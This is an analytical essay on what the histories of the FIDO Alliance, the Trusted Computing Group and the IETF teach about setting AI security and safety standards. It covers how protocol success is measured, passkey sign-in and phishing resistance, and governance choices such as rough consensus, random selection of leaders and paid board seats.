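# What FIDO, the Trusted Computing Group and the IETF teach about setting AI security and safety standards

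## The three bodies and how to judge their success

A technical standard is a published set of requirements that many parties follow so that their products work together or meet a common level. Standards set the shape of an electric plug, how a browser encrypts a page, and how a phone proves its owner's identity to a bank. AI companies have begun to write their own standards for AI security (protecting AI systems from attackers) and AI safety (keeping AI systems from doing serious harm). Three older bodies wrote security standards for computers and the internet, with very different results. The FIDO Alliance made it common to sign in without a password. The Trusted Computing Group put a security chip into most personal computers, but the chip long went largely unused. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wrote the protocols that encrypt the web, some of which took decades to spread.

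A specification is the text that states exactly what a product must do to follow a standard. Many of the specifications discussed here describe protocols, which are rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) points out that the distinction between a protocol and a standard is unclear in practice, because a protocol that enough people adopt becomes a standard whether or not any committee has approved it.

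Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), have government recognition, and ISO works through national standards bodies. A consortium is a group of organisations, mostly companies, that writes standards without a government mandate. A single company can also write a specification and persuade others to adopt it. Bucknall and colleagues borrow these categories from the legal scholar Brad Biddle. Specifications often move from one category to another. The browser company Netscape developed SSL, the first widely used encryption protocol for the web, on its own. The IETF adopted it, renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) and published it in 1999. The Trusted Computing Group's chip specification moved from a consortium to a formal body when ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards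 approved version 2.0 as an international standard, according to the group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025).

### The IETF, the Trusted Computing Group and the FIDO Alliance

The IETF began on 16 January 1986 at a meeting in San Diego of 21 people, all with ties to the US government, according to The Register's *Happy 30th birthday, IETF* (2016). *Happy 30th Birthday to the IETF!* (Kolkman, 2016) reprints its draft charter, which concerned the "near-term planning and operation of the DoD Internet", meaning the Defense Department's network. Within two years anyone could take part. The IETF still has no members, but by its own count more than 7,000 people a year write a document, join a mailing-list discussion or attend a meeting. They take part as individuals, so the IETF is only loosely a consortium, though technology companies pay some of them to do it full-time. It also doesn't rely on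 dues. The 2025 budget in IETF Administration LLC's *Statement of Activity* (2025) put revenue at $13.6 million, including $7.3 million in cash and $1 million for the endowment from the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, about $2.5 million from meeting fees and $1.6 million from sponsors. The IETF's main output is a series of free documents called Requests for Comments, or RFCs, which include the specifications for TLS and much of the internet's other technology.

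Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in October 1999. *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced* (Markoff, 2002) reported that they said they wanted a cryptographic system that would ensure privacy and protect intellectual property. The alliance produced the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or firmware component that stores keys and records what software a computer started. In April 2003 AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft replaced the alliance with an incorporated body, the Trusted Computing Group, which had a board, several classes of membership and annual dues of $7,500 to $50,000. Most of the alliance's 200 or so members learned of the change from a mass e-mail on the morning of the announcement, according to *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003). Fourteen months later, a briefing by the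 Trusted Computing Group (2004) listed 69 members, so at most about a third of the original members had joined. The group now lists dues of $2,500 to $15,000 a year and has extended its work to storage drives, vehicles and small connected devices, but the TPM remains its best-known product.

The FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) Alliance launched in February 2013, with PayPal, the computer maker Lenovo and the start-up Nok Nok Labs among its founders. Its members pay annual dues and now include Apple, Google and Microsoft. The alliance writes specifications for signing in with a cryptographic key instead of a password, and it certifies products that follow them. The public knows the result as the passkey, a private key held by the user's device or password manager. Shamas (2026), the alliance's chief marketing officer, reports that there were just over 100 certified products in 2016 and gives the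 alliance's own estimate that 5 billion passkeys are now in use.

Three younger consortia do comparable work for AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members train the most capable general-purpose models and work together on shared safety practices. MLCommons grew out of a project to compare the speed of machine-learning hardware and now also publishes tests of how AI models respond to hazardous requests. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) since December 2025. Anthropic created MCP as a common format for connecting AI agents to outside tools.

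### What counts as a successful protocol

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008, RFC 5218) is an account from the IETF community of why some protocols spread and others do not. It defines a successful protocol as one that "both meets its original goals and is widely deployed". A wildly successful protocol, such as the web's basic protocol, HTTP, goes far beyond its original goals in purpose, scale or both. A protocol fails if no mainstream products implement it, nobody deploys or enables it, or nobody has an application that uses it. All three are true of every new protocol at first, so Thaler and Aboba advise waiting some five to ten years before judging an average one.

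"What Makes for a Successful Protocol?" (RFC 5218) draws its success factors from eight case studies and finds that two matter much more than the others. The protocol has to meet a real need, so that the benefits of deploying it outweigh the costs, and it has to be incrementally deployable, so that early adopters gain something even if no one else adopts it. It also helps greatly if those who must do the work are the ones who benefit. This was not the case for multicast between networks, which sends one stream of data to many receivers at once, because every router along the path had to support it while most of the gain went to the makers of applications. Network address translation, which lets a household's devices share one internet address, met this condition easily because anyone who wanted it could install it without anyone else's cooperation.

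The TPM is an awkward case by this measure, because people disputed from the start whether it would benefit the computer's owner. Markoff reported that, according to people who had examined the specification, the technology could let a third party act on a list of the software on someone's machine, for example by refusing to play a copy-protected film. In that case a film studio would benefit from a chip in someone else's computer. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson predicted, before the chip was in wide use, that the standard would favour established companies over new entrants. The companies described other purposes that would benefit the owner directly, such as detecting viruses and securing online purchases.

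Openness tends to matter when rival protocols offer similar benefits. Many people think IPv4, the internet's addressing protocol, beat a competitor from the software company Novell mainly because its code was free, even though Novell's protocol was arguably better designed at first. Freedom from patents and licence fees also helps, as does a specification that anybody can read. The Wireless Application Protocol, an early standard for browsing on mobile phones, had neither, and taking part in its maintenance cost $27,000. Thaler and Aboba also list a maintenance process open to everyone affected, although they found that it made little difference until a protocol had already caught on.

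The seventh and last of the basic factors is good technical design, which they judged to have minimal effect on early success. Security is not one of the seven and appears only in a supplementary list of factors that help a protocol become wildly successful, along with extensibility and the absence of a hard limit on growth. They attribute this to attackers taking little interest in a protocol until enough people use it to make it a worthwhile target. Early HTTP and the first version of SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely, both flourished even though HTTP sent passwords across the network in readable form and SSH let an attacker sit between the two ends of a connection. They think protocols tend to fail when a security flaw is combined with a design too rigid to allow a repair.

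Shipping a protocol first and adding security later can leave its users unprotected for years. The IETF published the specification for HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, in 2000, yet Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default in 2017. The security extensions to the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, date from 2005, and their adoption remains in single digits, partly because each adopter gains little until others adopt too. These delays do not contradict Thaler and Aboba, who asked whether a protocol survives its early flaws. HTTP did survive, but its users went without protection in the meantime.

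RFC 5218 is also difficult to apply to security standards. One of its eight cases is Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, which used its underlying cipher wrongly and so did not keep intruders out. RFC 5218 describes WEP as successful because it was easy to deploy and had no alternative. By the RFC's own definition, WEP should not qualify, because it did not meet its original goal of privacy. Wide use is fair evidence that most protocols work, since people abandon an e-mail system that loses their mail, but users of a broken encryption scheme may notice nothing for years.

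### Five stages at which a standard can stop

It is therefore useful to separate five stages of a security standard that RFC 5218 partly combines: a body publishes the standard, manufacturers ship it in products, someone switches it on, other people or systems rely on it, and it reduces the harm it was meant to reduce. A standard can stop at any of these stages.

The clearest example of a standard that got little further than publication is Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the main rival in the 1980s to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that runs the internet. ISO and the CCITT, the ITU committee that later became its standardisation sector, developed OSI with the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and the computer maker DEC. Their committees set out to complete the specifications before anyone had built working implementations. Reconciling so many interests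 made the texts very complex, and engineers struggled to build compatible products from them. Bucknall and colleagues note that by the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their work by e-mail over TCP/IP. American and European mandates to use OSI faded, and it disappeared as a working suite, although the format of the digital certificates that websites use today comes from the OSI effort.

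The TPM reached the shipping stage, but most of the chips went unused for many years. David Grawrock, who led the writing of the specification, recalls in the Trusted Computing Group's anniversary account that the group first had to work out what it was building, then reassure suspicious companies and governments, then persuade manufacturers to put the chip in their machines. Getting people to use it was another task. Buyers get the chip with a new computer without having to do anything, so sales of computers with a TPM are poor evidence of its use.

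Passkeys have spread further, but many people who enable one do not use it regularly. The alliance reports that 75 per cent of people have enabled at least one passkey, while 49 per cent use them whenever they can or most of the time. This gap matters for security as well as convenience, because as long as a website accepts the old password, a criminal can trick the user into typing it on a fake page.

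WEP reached the fourth stage. Households and offices relied on it to keep strangers off their wireless networks. This probably made matters worse, because people who believe a connection is private will send things over it that they otherwise wouldn't.

HTTPS has reached the fifth and last stage. It was designed to stop anyone who controls the network between a browser and a website from reading the page or altering it unnoticed, and it does so when both sides use it properly. It does not stop fraud by a fake website, which can obtain a certificate and encrypt its traffic like any other. This stage is harder to judge than the others because one can count products and settings but not the interceptions that never took place. The case that HTTPS has reached it rests mainly on what the encryption is known to prevent and how much of the web now uses it.

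### How much three cases can show

The IETF, the Trusted Computing Group and the FIDO Alliance are prominent because their standards reached a great many machines. The comparison leaves out consortia that dissolved after two years with nothing in use, which may have made many of the same choices. The three cases can suggest conditions for success but cannot prove what caused it. RFC 5218 has a similar weakness. It uses eight cases chosen from many to illustrate its argument and relies on its own ratings of them. It also warns that failed designs can have some of the success factors.

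Several causes also tend to act at once. HTTPS became widespread after a free certificate service opened, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on federal websites by the end of 2016. All of this happened within a few years, so nobody can say with confidence how much any one of these measures would have increased the use of HTTPS on its own.

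These lessons are harder to apply to AI because its protocols can spread quickly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers (small programs that offer tools to AI agents) about fifteen months after the protocol's release in November 2024. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. On the timescale that Thaler and Aboba recommend, it would be too early to call MCP a success or a failure before the end of 2029.

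## Choosing the problem: FIDO and sign-in without passwords

A password is a secret that people have to reveal each time they use it, and anyone who gets hold of it can sign in as them. *A Tour of WebAuthn* (Langley, 2024) describes several ways this happens. People use the same few passwords on many sites, so a thief who steals them from one site can get into accounts on others. Phishing tricks people into typing their passwords into fake websites. Software also leaks passwords. Facebook, for example, unintentionally logged hundreds of millions of them over many years.

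The FIDO Alliance set out to let people prove who they are to a website without sending it anything that a thief could reuse. Its protocol relies on digital signatures. The user's device generates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it gives to the website. The device signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that message. Nobody can use the public key to sign anything or work out the private key, so a thief who copies a website's database of public keys can't use it to sign in to any account.

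### Registration and sign-in, step by step

*Web Authentication* (2026) sets the rules for browsers and websites. It is the current version of WebAuthn, one of many common web specifications written by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). FIDO writes the companion protocol between a computer and a separate security device.

Suppose a customer of a bank at example.com wants to register her phone. She signs in as she usually does, and the bank's page asks the browser to create a credential for example.com. She approves with a fingerprint or a PIN. The phone then generates a key pair for that domain alone, stores the private key with the domain name, and sends the public key to the bank, which saves it with her account. If she registers with a shop the next day, the phone generates a different pair, so the bank and the shop cannot tell by comparing keys that they share a customer.

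When she comes back to sign in, five things happen:

1. The bank sends her browser a new random number, called a challenge, and asks for a signature from a key registered for example.com.
2. The browser compares example.com with the address of the page that made the request. If the page has no right to use that name, the browser stops and returns an error.
3. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the page's actual address. It passes a hash of this record to the phone. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.
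4. The phone looks for a private key stored under example.com, asks the customer to approve, and signs.
5. The bank checks that the record contains the challenge it has just issued and its own address, and that the signature fits the public key it saved at registration.

The signature is s = Sign(k, A ‖ H(C)), where k is the private key, C is the browser's record, H(C) is its hash, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A is data from the phone, including a hash of the domain name and a flag showing that the user approved. Because the signature covers both pieces, nobody can change the challenge or the address afterwards without making the signature invalid. Someone who finds an old signature in a server's logs can't sign in with it, because the bank will have chosen a different challenge by then.

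### What happens at a look-alike address

Now suppose the customer clicks a link in an e-mail and lands on exampl3.com, an address Langley uses as an example. The page is a perfect copy of the bank's. The attacker has also connected to the real bank and obtained a genuine challenge, as any visitor can.

The attacker's page passes this challenge to the customer's browser and asks for a signature from her example.com key. The attack fails at the second step, when the browser compares example.com with the page's address, exampl3.com, and rejects the request. The attacker can avoid the error by asking for an exampl3.com key instead, but the phone has none. In both cases, the phone produces no signature for the attacker to pass on.

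The bank also runs its own checks. If a faulty browser skipped the comparison and let the phone sign, the record would still contain exampl3.com, and the bank would reject it. The attacker could not change the address to the bank's real one, because the signature would no longer match.

A password has no such protection. The customer types it into the fake page, and the attacker types it into the real one. A code sent by text message would not have protected her either. When the attacker enters the stolen password, the bank texts her a code, she types it into the fake page, and the attacker has it seconds later, while it is still valid. The bank can tell from the code that somebody received the message, but not which page she typed it into. Approving a prompt on the phone has the same weakness, because the customer may not realise that an attacker started the sign-in she is approving.

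Security researchers once rated one-time codes as resistant to phishing because they assumed that relaying the codes in real time was difficult. *Security Keys*, a Google paper by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, lowered that rating after attackers had succeeded against accounts protected by codes. The paper describes the device that became FIDO's first widely used product.

FIDO cannot stop an attacker who controls the customer's computer from waiting until she has signed in and then acting in her name. FIDO also depends on the browser to identify the site correctly, which the browser does using HTTPS. Google's original design included an extra check, where possible, for an attacker who had forged a website's certificate and intercepted the encrypted connection, but the record that the browser writes under the W3C's current text does not include it.

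### Why this problem suited a standard

The protocol aims to ensure that a signature made for one website and one sign-in attempt is useless at any other website or in any other attempt. A computer can check this by comparing two addresses or two numbers. It doesn't confuse exampl3.com with example.com, which people can easily do. W3C sets out the website's part of a sign-in as 25 numbered steps, most of which are checks with a definite result or simple bookkeeping. This precision later gave FIDO's certification programme something definite to test. An aim such as "make online accounts secure" would not have, because engineers could argue indefinitely about whether a product had met it.

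A precise aim had not been enough for earlier systems. Smart cards and browser certificates also use public-key signatures, and both were in use before FIDO. Smart cards needed a special reader and often extra software. Browsers handled certificates badly, and Lang and colleagues recall that some asked ordinary users to choose a cipher and a key length. According to Educated Guesswork's *A look at password security, Part IV*, websites also disliked having the browser control what their customers saw at sign-in, and WebAuthn gave them an interface they could build into their own pages. A FIDO Alliance presentation described the security key as a "Smartcard re-designed for modern consumer web". Most of the new work went into making familiar cryptography easy to adopt.

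Google was the obvious first adopter because it could make the change without any other company doing anything. It gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees, replacing devices that generated one-time codes. Lang and colleagues found that employees signed in faster with the keys, and that none of their sign-ins failed during the period studied, compared with 3 per cent of those using one-time codes. Google's support staff estimated that the change saved thousands of hours a year. Each key cost about as much as an old device, but Google bought roughly two per employee, so it spent more on hardware and considered the extra expense worthwhile.

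These figures come from the company that designed the product, and the timing data for employees cover only two days, but the figures still help explain why a company would want to go first. Lang and colleagues admit that the main benefit, protection from phishing, was hard to quantify. Faster sign-in and fewer help-desk calls were visible within months, and a manager could justify the purchase with those benefits alone.

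Dropbox and GitHub began accepting security keys in 2015. Neither had to wait for the other, and a user could register the same key with both. Keys sold for as little as $6, and Google had published a working server in about 2,000 lines of code. FIDO therefore met a real need and benefited early adopters, the two conditions that Thaler and Aboba consider most important.

It did depend on browsers, however. *Security Keys* (2018), a post on Langley's blog ImperialViolet, explains that until 2018 no browser had implemented the interface in FIDO's own specification. Websites instead used a hidden extension that Google had built into Chrome, or an add-on for Firefox. Google had an advantage that few first adopters have, because it ran the website, made the browser and employed the first users. A bank that invented the same protocol on its own would have had to persuade a browser company to support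 it before gaining anything.

Companies were also already paying for the problem. App Developer Magazine's *The FIDO Alliance Announces FIDO 1.0 Specifications* cited a Verizon report that weak or stolen credentials had played a part in more than 76 per cent of the breaches it analysed. The Black Hat presentation *WebAuthn 101* (2019) counted more than 4.3 billion leaked credentials and 110 million accounts that had to be secured again as a precaution. Businesses were buying code generators, sending text messages and paying staff to reset passwords. FIDO could compete for that money, which is much easier than persuading businesses to pay for protection against a loss they have never suffered.

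### From security keys to passkeys

The alliance published its first two final specifications on 9 December 2014 (FIDO Alliance, *FIDO 1.0 Specifications Are Published and Final*, 2014). The analyst firm KuppingerCole said the work took just over 20 months and thought this might be a record for a standard in its field. The Universal Authentication Framework (UAF) replaced the password with a check on the user's own device, such as a fingerprint. Universal 2nd Factor (U2F), based on Google's design, kept the password and added a security key, a small device that the user usually plugs into a USB port and touches. Slides from the FIDO Alliance (2015) presented them as separate experiences, "passwordless" and "second factor".

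U2F kept the password because anyone who found a lost key could otherwise have signed in with it. The keys also could not list their owner's accounts. To make them cheap, manufacturers gave them very little memory. A typical key encrypts the information needed to recreate the private key for each website and gives the result to that website to store, instead of storing every private key itself. The website sends the encrypted information back at the next sign-in, and only the original device can decrypt it. One device can therefore serve any number of websites, but the user has to type a username first so that the website knows what to send back.

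FIDO2, the next generation, removed both limits. It consists of WebAuthn and a new protocol for security keys. A device can now store the account along with the key, so the user doesn't have to type a username. It can also require a PIN or a fingerprint, so a thief needs more than the device to sign in. The PIN is never sent to the website, so the website can't leak it. FIDO2 also lets a phone or laptop act as a security key, and some computers use the TPM to help with this. The W3C gave WebAuthn final approval in March 2019, according to the software company Ubisecure, and most major browsers had implemented it by the end of the decade.

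The FIDO Alliance conceded in *How FIDO Addresses a Full Range of Use Cases* (2022) that FIDO had still not achieved large-scale consumer adoption. It explained that people did not want to buy a security key, register it with each website, carry it around or deal with the consequences of losing it. The alliance might have expected this, because earlier devices that displayed one-time codes had never caught on with consumers either.

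Using the phone or laptop itself cost nothing extra, but the private key stayed on that device. Someone who replaced a phone lost every credential on it and had to fall back on passwords and register again with each website. So website operators kept the password, often as the only way to sign in. Shikiar, then the alliance's executive director, called account recovery the main barrier to mass adoption.

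This was partly because the alliance had defined the problem narrowly. The protocol specified exactly how a device proves that it holds a key, but left each website to decide what to do when the device was gone. A large employer has a help desk that can check an employee's identity and issue a new key. Most consumers have no equivalent, and they are much more likely to lose a phone than to be the target of a skilled phishing attack.

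The 2022 paper proposed two remedies. The first was to let a user's devices copy private keys between them through an account with a company such as Apple or Google, so that a new phone would receive all the old phone's credentials. The second was to let a phone sign on behalf of a nearby computer, which helps when someone's devices come from companies that don't synchronise with each other. The user scans a code on the computer's screen, and the two devices use Bluetooth to confirm that they are close together, so that an attacker in another country can't take the computer's place.

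In May 2022 the three largest makers of operating systems backed the plan in a statement published by the FIDO Alliance, *Apple, Google & Microsoft Commit To Expanded Support For FIDO Standard*. Apple had coined the word "passkey" and let everyone else use it. Shikiar, by now the alliance's chief executive, dates the introduction of passkeys to 2022 in Biometric Update's *FIDO's Andrew Shikiar predicts the triumph of wallets in 2026* (2026).

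To synchronise keys, Apple, Google and Microsoft had to change the software they supplied with their devices, but the standard did not have to change. The alliance pointed out that its specifications had never forbidden synchronisation, and the proposed amendments only made synchronised keys more convenient to use. Ten years after the alliance formed, its protocol was sound and browsers supported it, but consumers had good reason to avoid it until those three companies solved a problem that the specifications had left open.

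### What synchronising gave up

A synchronised passkey resists phishing in the same way as a security key, because the browser still compares the addresses and the bank still checks the signature. But the bank can no longer be sure that the private key exists in only one place. A security key is designed to prevent anyone from extracting the private key, even someone holding the device. An attacker who takes over the customer's Apple or Google account may be able to obtain all her synchronised passkeys at once.

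The alliance acknowledged this in 2022, writing that the security of synchronised credentials depends on how well the platform company protects its accounts and how it restores access to someone who has lost every device. It assessed these credentials against the three-level scale then used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which put passwords roughly at the lowest level, two-factor sign-in in the middle and phishing-resistant hardware at the top. FIDO's hardware keys could reach the top level, but the alliance said synchronised credentials might not. It compared the protection that platforms gave many of their users to the middle level.

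Corella (2023), in *Overcoming the UX Challenges Faced by FIDO Credentials in the Consumer Space*, objected that a user has to enrol a new device with the platform company using a password, which an attacker can phish. On this view, synchronising moves the phishing problem from the bank to Apple or Google. The alliance answers that the platforms use additional factors and look for suspicious behaviour, which most websites can't do nearly as well. That is probably true, and synchronising is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise reuse one password everywhere. But the bank can't verify the platform's account recovery by machine, as it can a signature and an address, so it has to take it on trust.

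WebAuthn does at least let the bank see, from two flags in the signed data, whether the device is allowed to copy the key elsewhere and whether a copy currently exists. The bank can accept a synchronised passkey for looking at a balance and ask for something more before a large transfer. An employer that needs the highest assurance can still issue hardware keys. However, many security keys have an older safeguard that counts their signatures so that a website can notice if two copies of a key are in use, and this makes no sense when the user is supposed to have several copies.

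### The TPM's designers began without one problem

The TPM's designers started with a much vaguer aim. Grawrock, the TPM's lead author, told the Trusted Computing Group in 2025 that at the beginning "we didn't know what we were building". His colleague Dave Challener remembers worries about credit card numbers crossing the internet, viruses and early ransomware. He says they wanted the chip to solve all of these problems, "or at least make it possible" to solve them.

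A security key stops a particular attack as soon as a website accepts it, but a chip that makes solutions possible does nothing until somebody writes software that uses it. In the early years, it wasn't clear who would write that software or what they would gain. Steve Hanna, who joined later, recalls a group that already had a chip for securing PCs and was asking what else it could do with it.

The broad aim also made the engineering harder. Monty Wiseman, another designer, says they wanted something any platform could use, including servers, network equipment and industrial systems. Five or six competing vendors each had a different way of connecting the chip to the rest of the computer, and he had to negotiate a common set of interfaces. The designers wanted signatures to show when someone had signed a contract, but the chip couldn't keep time because it had no battery, so they had to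 devise a complicated procedure. Challener says that before TPM 2.0, almost every kind of object inside the chip seemed to need its own method of authorisation, which made it difficult to write programs for the chip.

These recollections date from about 25 years later and were published by the organisation whose work they celebrate, but people in that position have little reason to exaggerate their early confusion. A general-purpose component can also prove useful in ways its designers did not foresee. Some laptops now use the TPM to protect FIDO keys, a purpose nobody could have written into the original specification. But a consortium that develops a general-purpose component has to wait for somebody else to find the use, and it can't tell the first buyer what the product will do for them.

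FIDO's history suggests how much the choice of first adopter matters too. Security keys were quickly worthwhile for a company with 50,000 employees and a help desk, but hardly at all for someone who wanted to check a bank balance on a new phone. The protocol was equally sound for both, yet the alliance needed most of a decade and the help of three platform companies to make it worthwhile for consumers. The first condition for success is therefore a narrow problem with a solution that a machine can check and that benefits the first adopter even if nobody else follows.

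## Deciding who takes part, who decides and who holds the patents

FIDO's sign-in protocol reached most consumers only after Apple, Google and Microsoft built it into their products. A standards body depends on companies like these, which are free to ignore it. They are more likely to implement a specification if they had a say in it and do not expect another participant to sue them over a patent. The IETF gives a say to anyone who participates, while FIDO and the Trusted Computing Group limit it to members and give most of it to those who pay the most.

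### How a proposal becomes an RFC

An IETF standard starts as an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can write and post on the IETF's website. The writer then looks for a working group to adopt it. A working group is a set of volunteers with a mailing list, a written charter and one or more chairs. Once the group adopts the draft, it controls the text, and the writer has to record what the group decides. Participants argue over successive versions on the mailing list and at the IETF's three meetings a year. When the chair thinks the text is ready, they issue a working-group last call, a final request for objections.

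The draft then goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, whose members, the area directors, each oversee a field such as security or routing. They ask the whole IETF for comments in a second "last call", review the text themselves, and approve it or send it back. After approval, editors prepare it for publication as an RFC. Nobody can alter a published RFC, so any change requires a new one.

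A writer can also take a draft to the steering group without going through a working group. Pete Resnick, an engineer at Qualcomm, did this with a paper on how the IETF makes decisions. The IETF's *Last Call* (2013) gave people four weeks, until 4 November, to comment. Hardie (2013) replied that the conversation was valuable and should continue, but recommended against publishing the paper. The steering group approved it two versions later, as the IETF's *Document Action* (2014) records. The 19-page text, which changed no rules, was published as RFC 7282 in June 2014, eight months after the last call.

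### Rough consensus

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how a chair should decide whether a group has agreed. The IETF asks for rough consensus, which means the group must answer every objection, though some objectors may remain unsatisfied. Suppose an engineer complains that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The others may agree and still choose X because they already have well-tested code for something similar. If the chair is satisfied that they considered the objection properly, the group can go ahead.

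Resnick uses two examples to show how rough consensus differs from voting. In the first, a hundred people say a protocol is ready, but a few warn that it will congest the network and has no way of slowing down. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the second, a handful of experts agree on a design, except for one who prefers his own algorithm. The others explain that the existing algorithm is proven and works well enough, even on his hardware. He then gets a hundred people to write in support of him, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, including some from sales and marketing. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick argues that the chair can still declare rough consensus, even with five people in favour and a hundred against.

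This makes it hard for a large employer to win by sending more people. It also suits a body with no members, because nobody could say who was entitled to vote. At meetings, chairs often ask people to hum for or against a proposal instead of raising their hands. A hum gives the chair a rough idea of the support without producing a number that people might treat as a result. Resnick thinks the hum should only help the chair decide where to begin the discussion.

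He also warns against trading objections. If two engineers each find a real fault in the other's proposal and agree to keep quiet, the specification ends up with both faults. This is especially dangerous in a security standard, because an attacker needs only one of them.

The method depends heavily on the chair's judgement. An objector can appeal, but Resnick concedes that an appeal in the case of the hundred colleagues would be incredibly difficult to sort out. He also admits that many IETF groups do not work the way he describes, and that some chairs simply go with the louder hum. The IETF's older guidelines partly encourage this by stating that 51 per cent is not rough consensus and 99 per cent is better than rough. Resnick's paper is only informational, so it does not require chairs to stop counting.

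### Choosing leaders by lot

The area directors have considerable power over what the IETF publishes, so it matters who appoints them. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, describes an unusual method in which a committee of ten randomly chosen volunteers fills about half the seats on the steering group and on the Internet Architecture Board each year. The Board oversees long-term technical direction. Members of both bodies normally serve two-year terms.

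The committee's chair, who has no vote on candidates, publishes the list of volunteers and the selection method at least a week before the draw. The method must use random data that nobody can know until the day of the draw, and anyone must be able to check the result. No more than two of the ten voting members may have the same employer. Without this limit, a company that employed half the volunteers would get five of the ten votes on average.

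Volunteers originally had to have attended three of the last five IETF meetings. A 2023 update to the eligibility rules also admits people who have recently chaired a working group or written several RFCs.

The committee gathers confidential comments and picks one candidate for each post. It cannot pick one of its own members, and the rules discourage candidates from campaigning. A second body must then approve each choice. The architecture board approves area directors, and the trustees of the Internet Society approve members of the architecture board.

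Participants can also remove a leader before the term ends. Twenty people eligible for the committee can petition for a recall, again with no more than two from one employer. The president of the Internet Society must then appoint someone to chair a recall committee and may not judge whether the complaint has merit. Ten more randomly chosen volunteers investigate, give the leader a chance to respond, and vote. Removal takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

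These rules make it hard for one company to control the appointments. But the draw can only select from people who already take part, and they are not representative of internet users.

### Who takes part in practice

In *The Web We Weave*, Khare, Karan and colleagues studied the IETF's e-mails and who had written documents together. They found that the most active tenth of participants sent almost 44 per cent of the e-mails and came from a fairly small group of organisations. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the same study, report that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of drafts from 2010 to 2019. They add that contributors from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. Critics say that companies have captured the IETF by paying employees to take part as individuals.

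*a curious alien at ietf102*, a newcomer's account published by CENTR, an association of European domain-name registries, describes "brutal replies" in working groups and a fee of $700 to $800 for a full meeting. It also questions how fair the process could be when Google could afford to send up to 60 people.

Corinne Cath has studied the IETF's culture by observing and interviewing its participants. Drawing on her work, Bucknall and colleagues report that confrontational ways of working keep out non-profit organisations. One woman quoted in Cath (2021) said that women get plenty of such treatment in their personal lives and that she did not need it at work too. In *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally*, Cath (2026) argues that the IETF's habits undermine its commitment to openness.

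The IETF's defenders have reasonable answers to the complaint about companies. Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025) reports that the IETF's chair, Roman Danyliw, named individual participation, whatever a person's employer, as one of the IETF's key principles. If working group chairs follow Resnick, Google's 60 engineers have only as much influence as their arguments merit. Groups are supposed to make final decisions on the mailing list, which is free to join. Khare and colleagues found that influence had become somewhat less concentrated over time. Experienced engineers would also write a large share of the drafts in any organisation. Even CENTR's writer accepted that a standard spreads more widely when the major companies take part in setting it.

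The complaint about manners is harder to answer. A rule that the group must answer every objection does not help people who have stopped objecting. Some of them may know about dangers that engineers at large companies rarely see, such as those facing people whose governments read their messages.

### Paying for a seat

The Trusted Computing Group's original membership classes included promoters, who paid the highest dues and sat on the board. Contributors paid less and could join the groups that wrote the specifications. Adopters paid the least and got early access to the specifications but did not help write them. FIDO also reserves board seats for its highest-paying members. Its sponsor members can join the working groups, and its associate members pay less and have a smaller role.

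Anyone can download the final specifications of FIDO and the Trusted Computing Group for free, but outsiders see less of the work beforehand than they do at the IETF. Anyone can read an Internet-Draft from the day it is posted, along with the mailing list arguments about it. FIDO published its first drafts for public review a year after its launch, ten months before the final versions. Outsiders could still report mistakes at that point, but the members had already made the main design choices.

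Working in private lets companies discuss unannounced products, and a small group with similar interests can move quickly, as FIDO did with its first specifications. It is less suitable when outsiders have reason to distrust the result. The Trusted Computing Group's predecessor published its first specification in 2000, and Anderson recalls in *Cryptography and Competition Policy* that it attracted little attention. By the time critics noticed, the group had already finished its design for a chip that would go in other people's computers.

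FIDO avoided some of this difficulty by taking the browser part of its second-generation protocol to the W3C, which develops its specifications in public. FIDO could not succeed without the browser companies, which were already used to working there.

### The board of the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation also sells membership, and it gives its top tier more control than similar bodies give theirs. Its eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. The gold members share one seat, and silver and associate members have none. Platinum members therefore hold eight of the nine seats.

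Bucknall and colleagues compared the foundation's charter, as it stood in early October 2026, with those of two other Linux Foundation bodies. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation looks after software for running programs across many servers, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a widely used toolkit for building AI models.

| Who is represented on the board | Agentic AI Foundation | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | PyTorch Foundation |
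|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One seat each | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold members | One seat in all | One seat per five members, up to three | One seat per three members |
| Silver members | None | One seat per ten members, up to three | One seat per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Chairs of two technical bodies and two project developers | One associate member and one technical council member |

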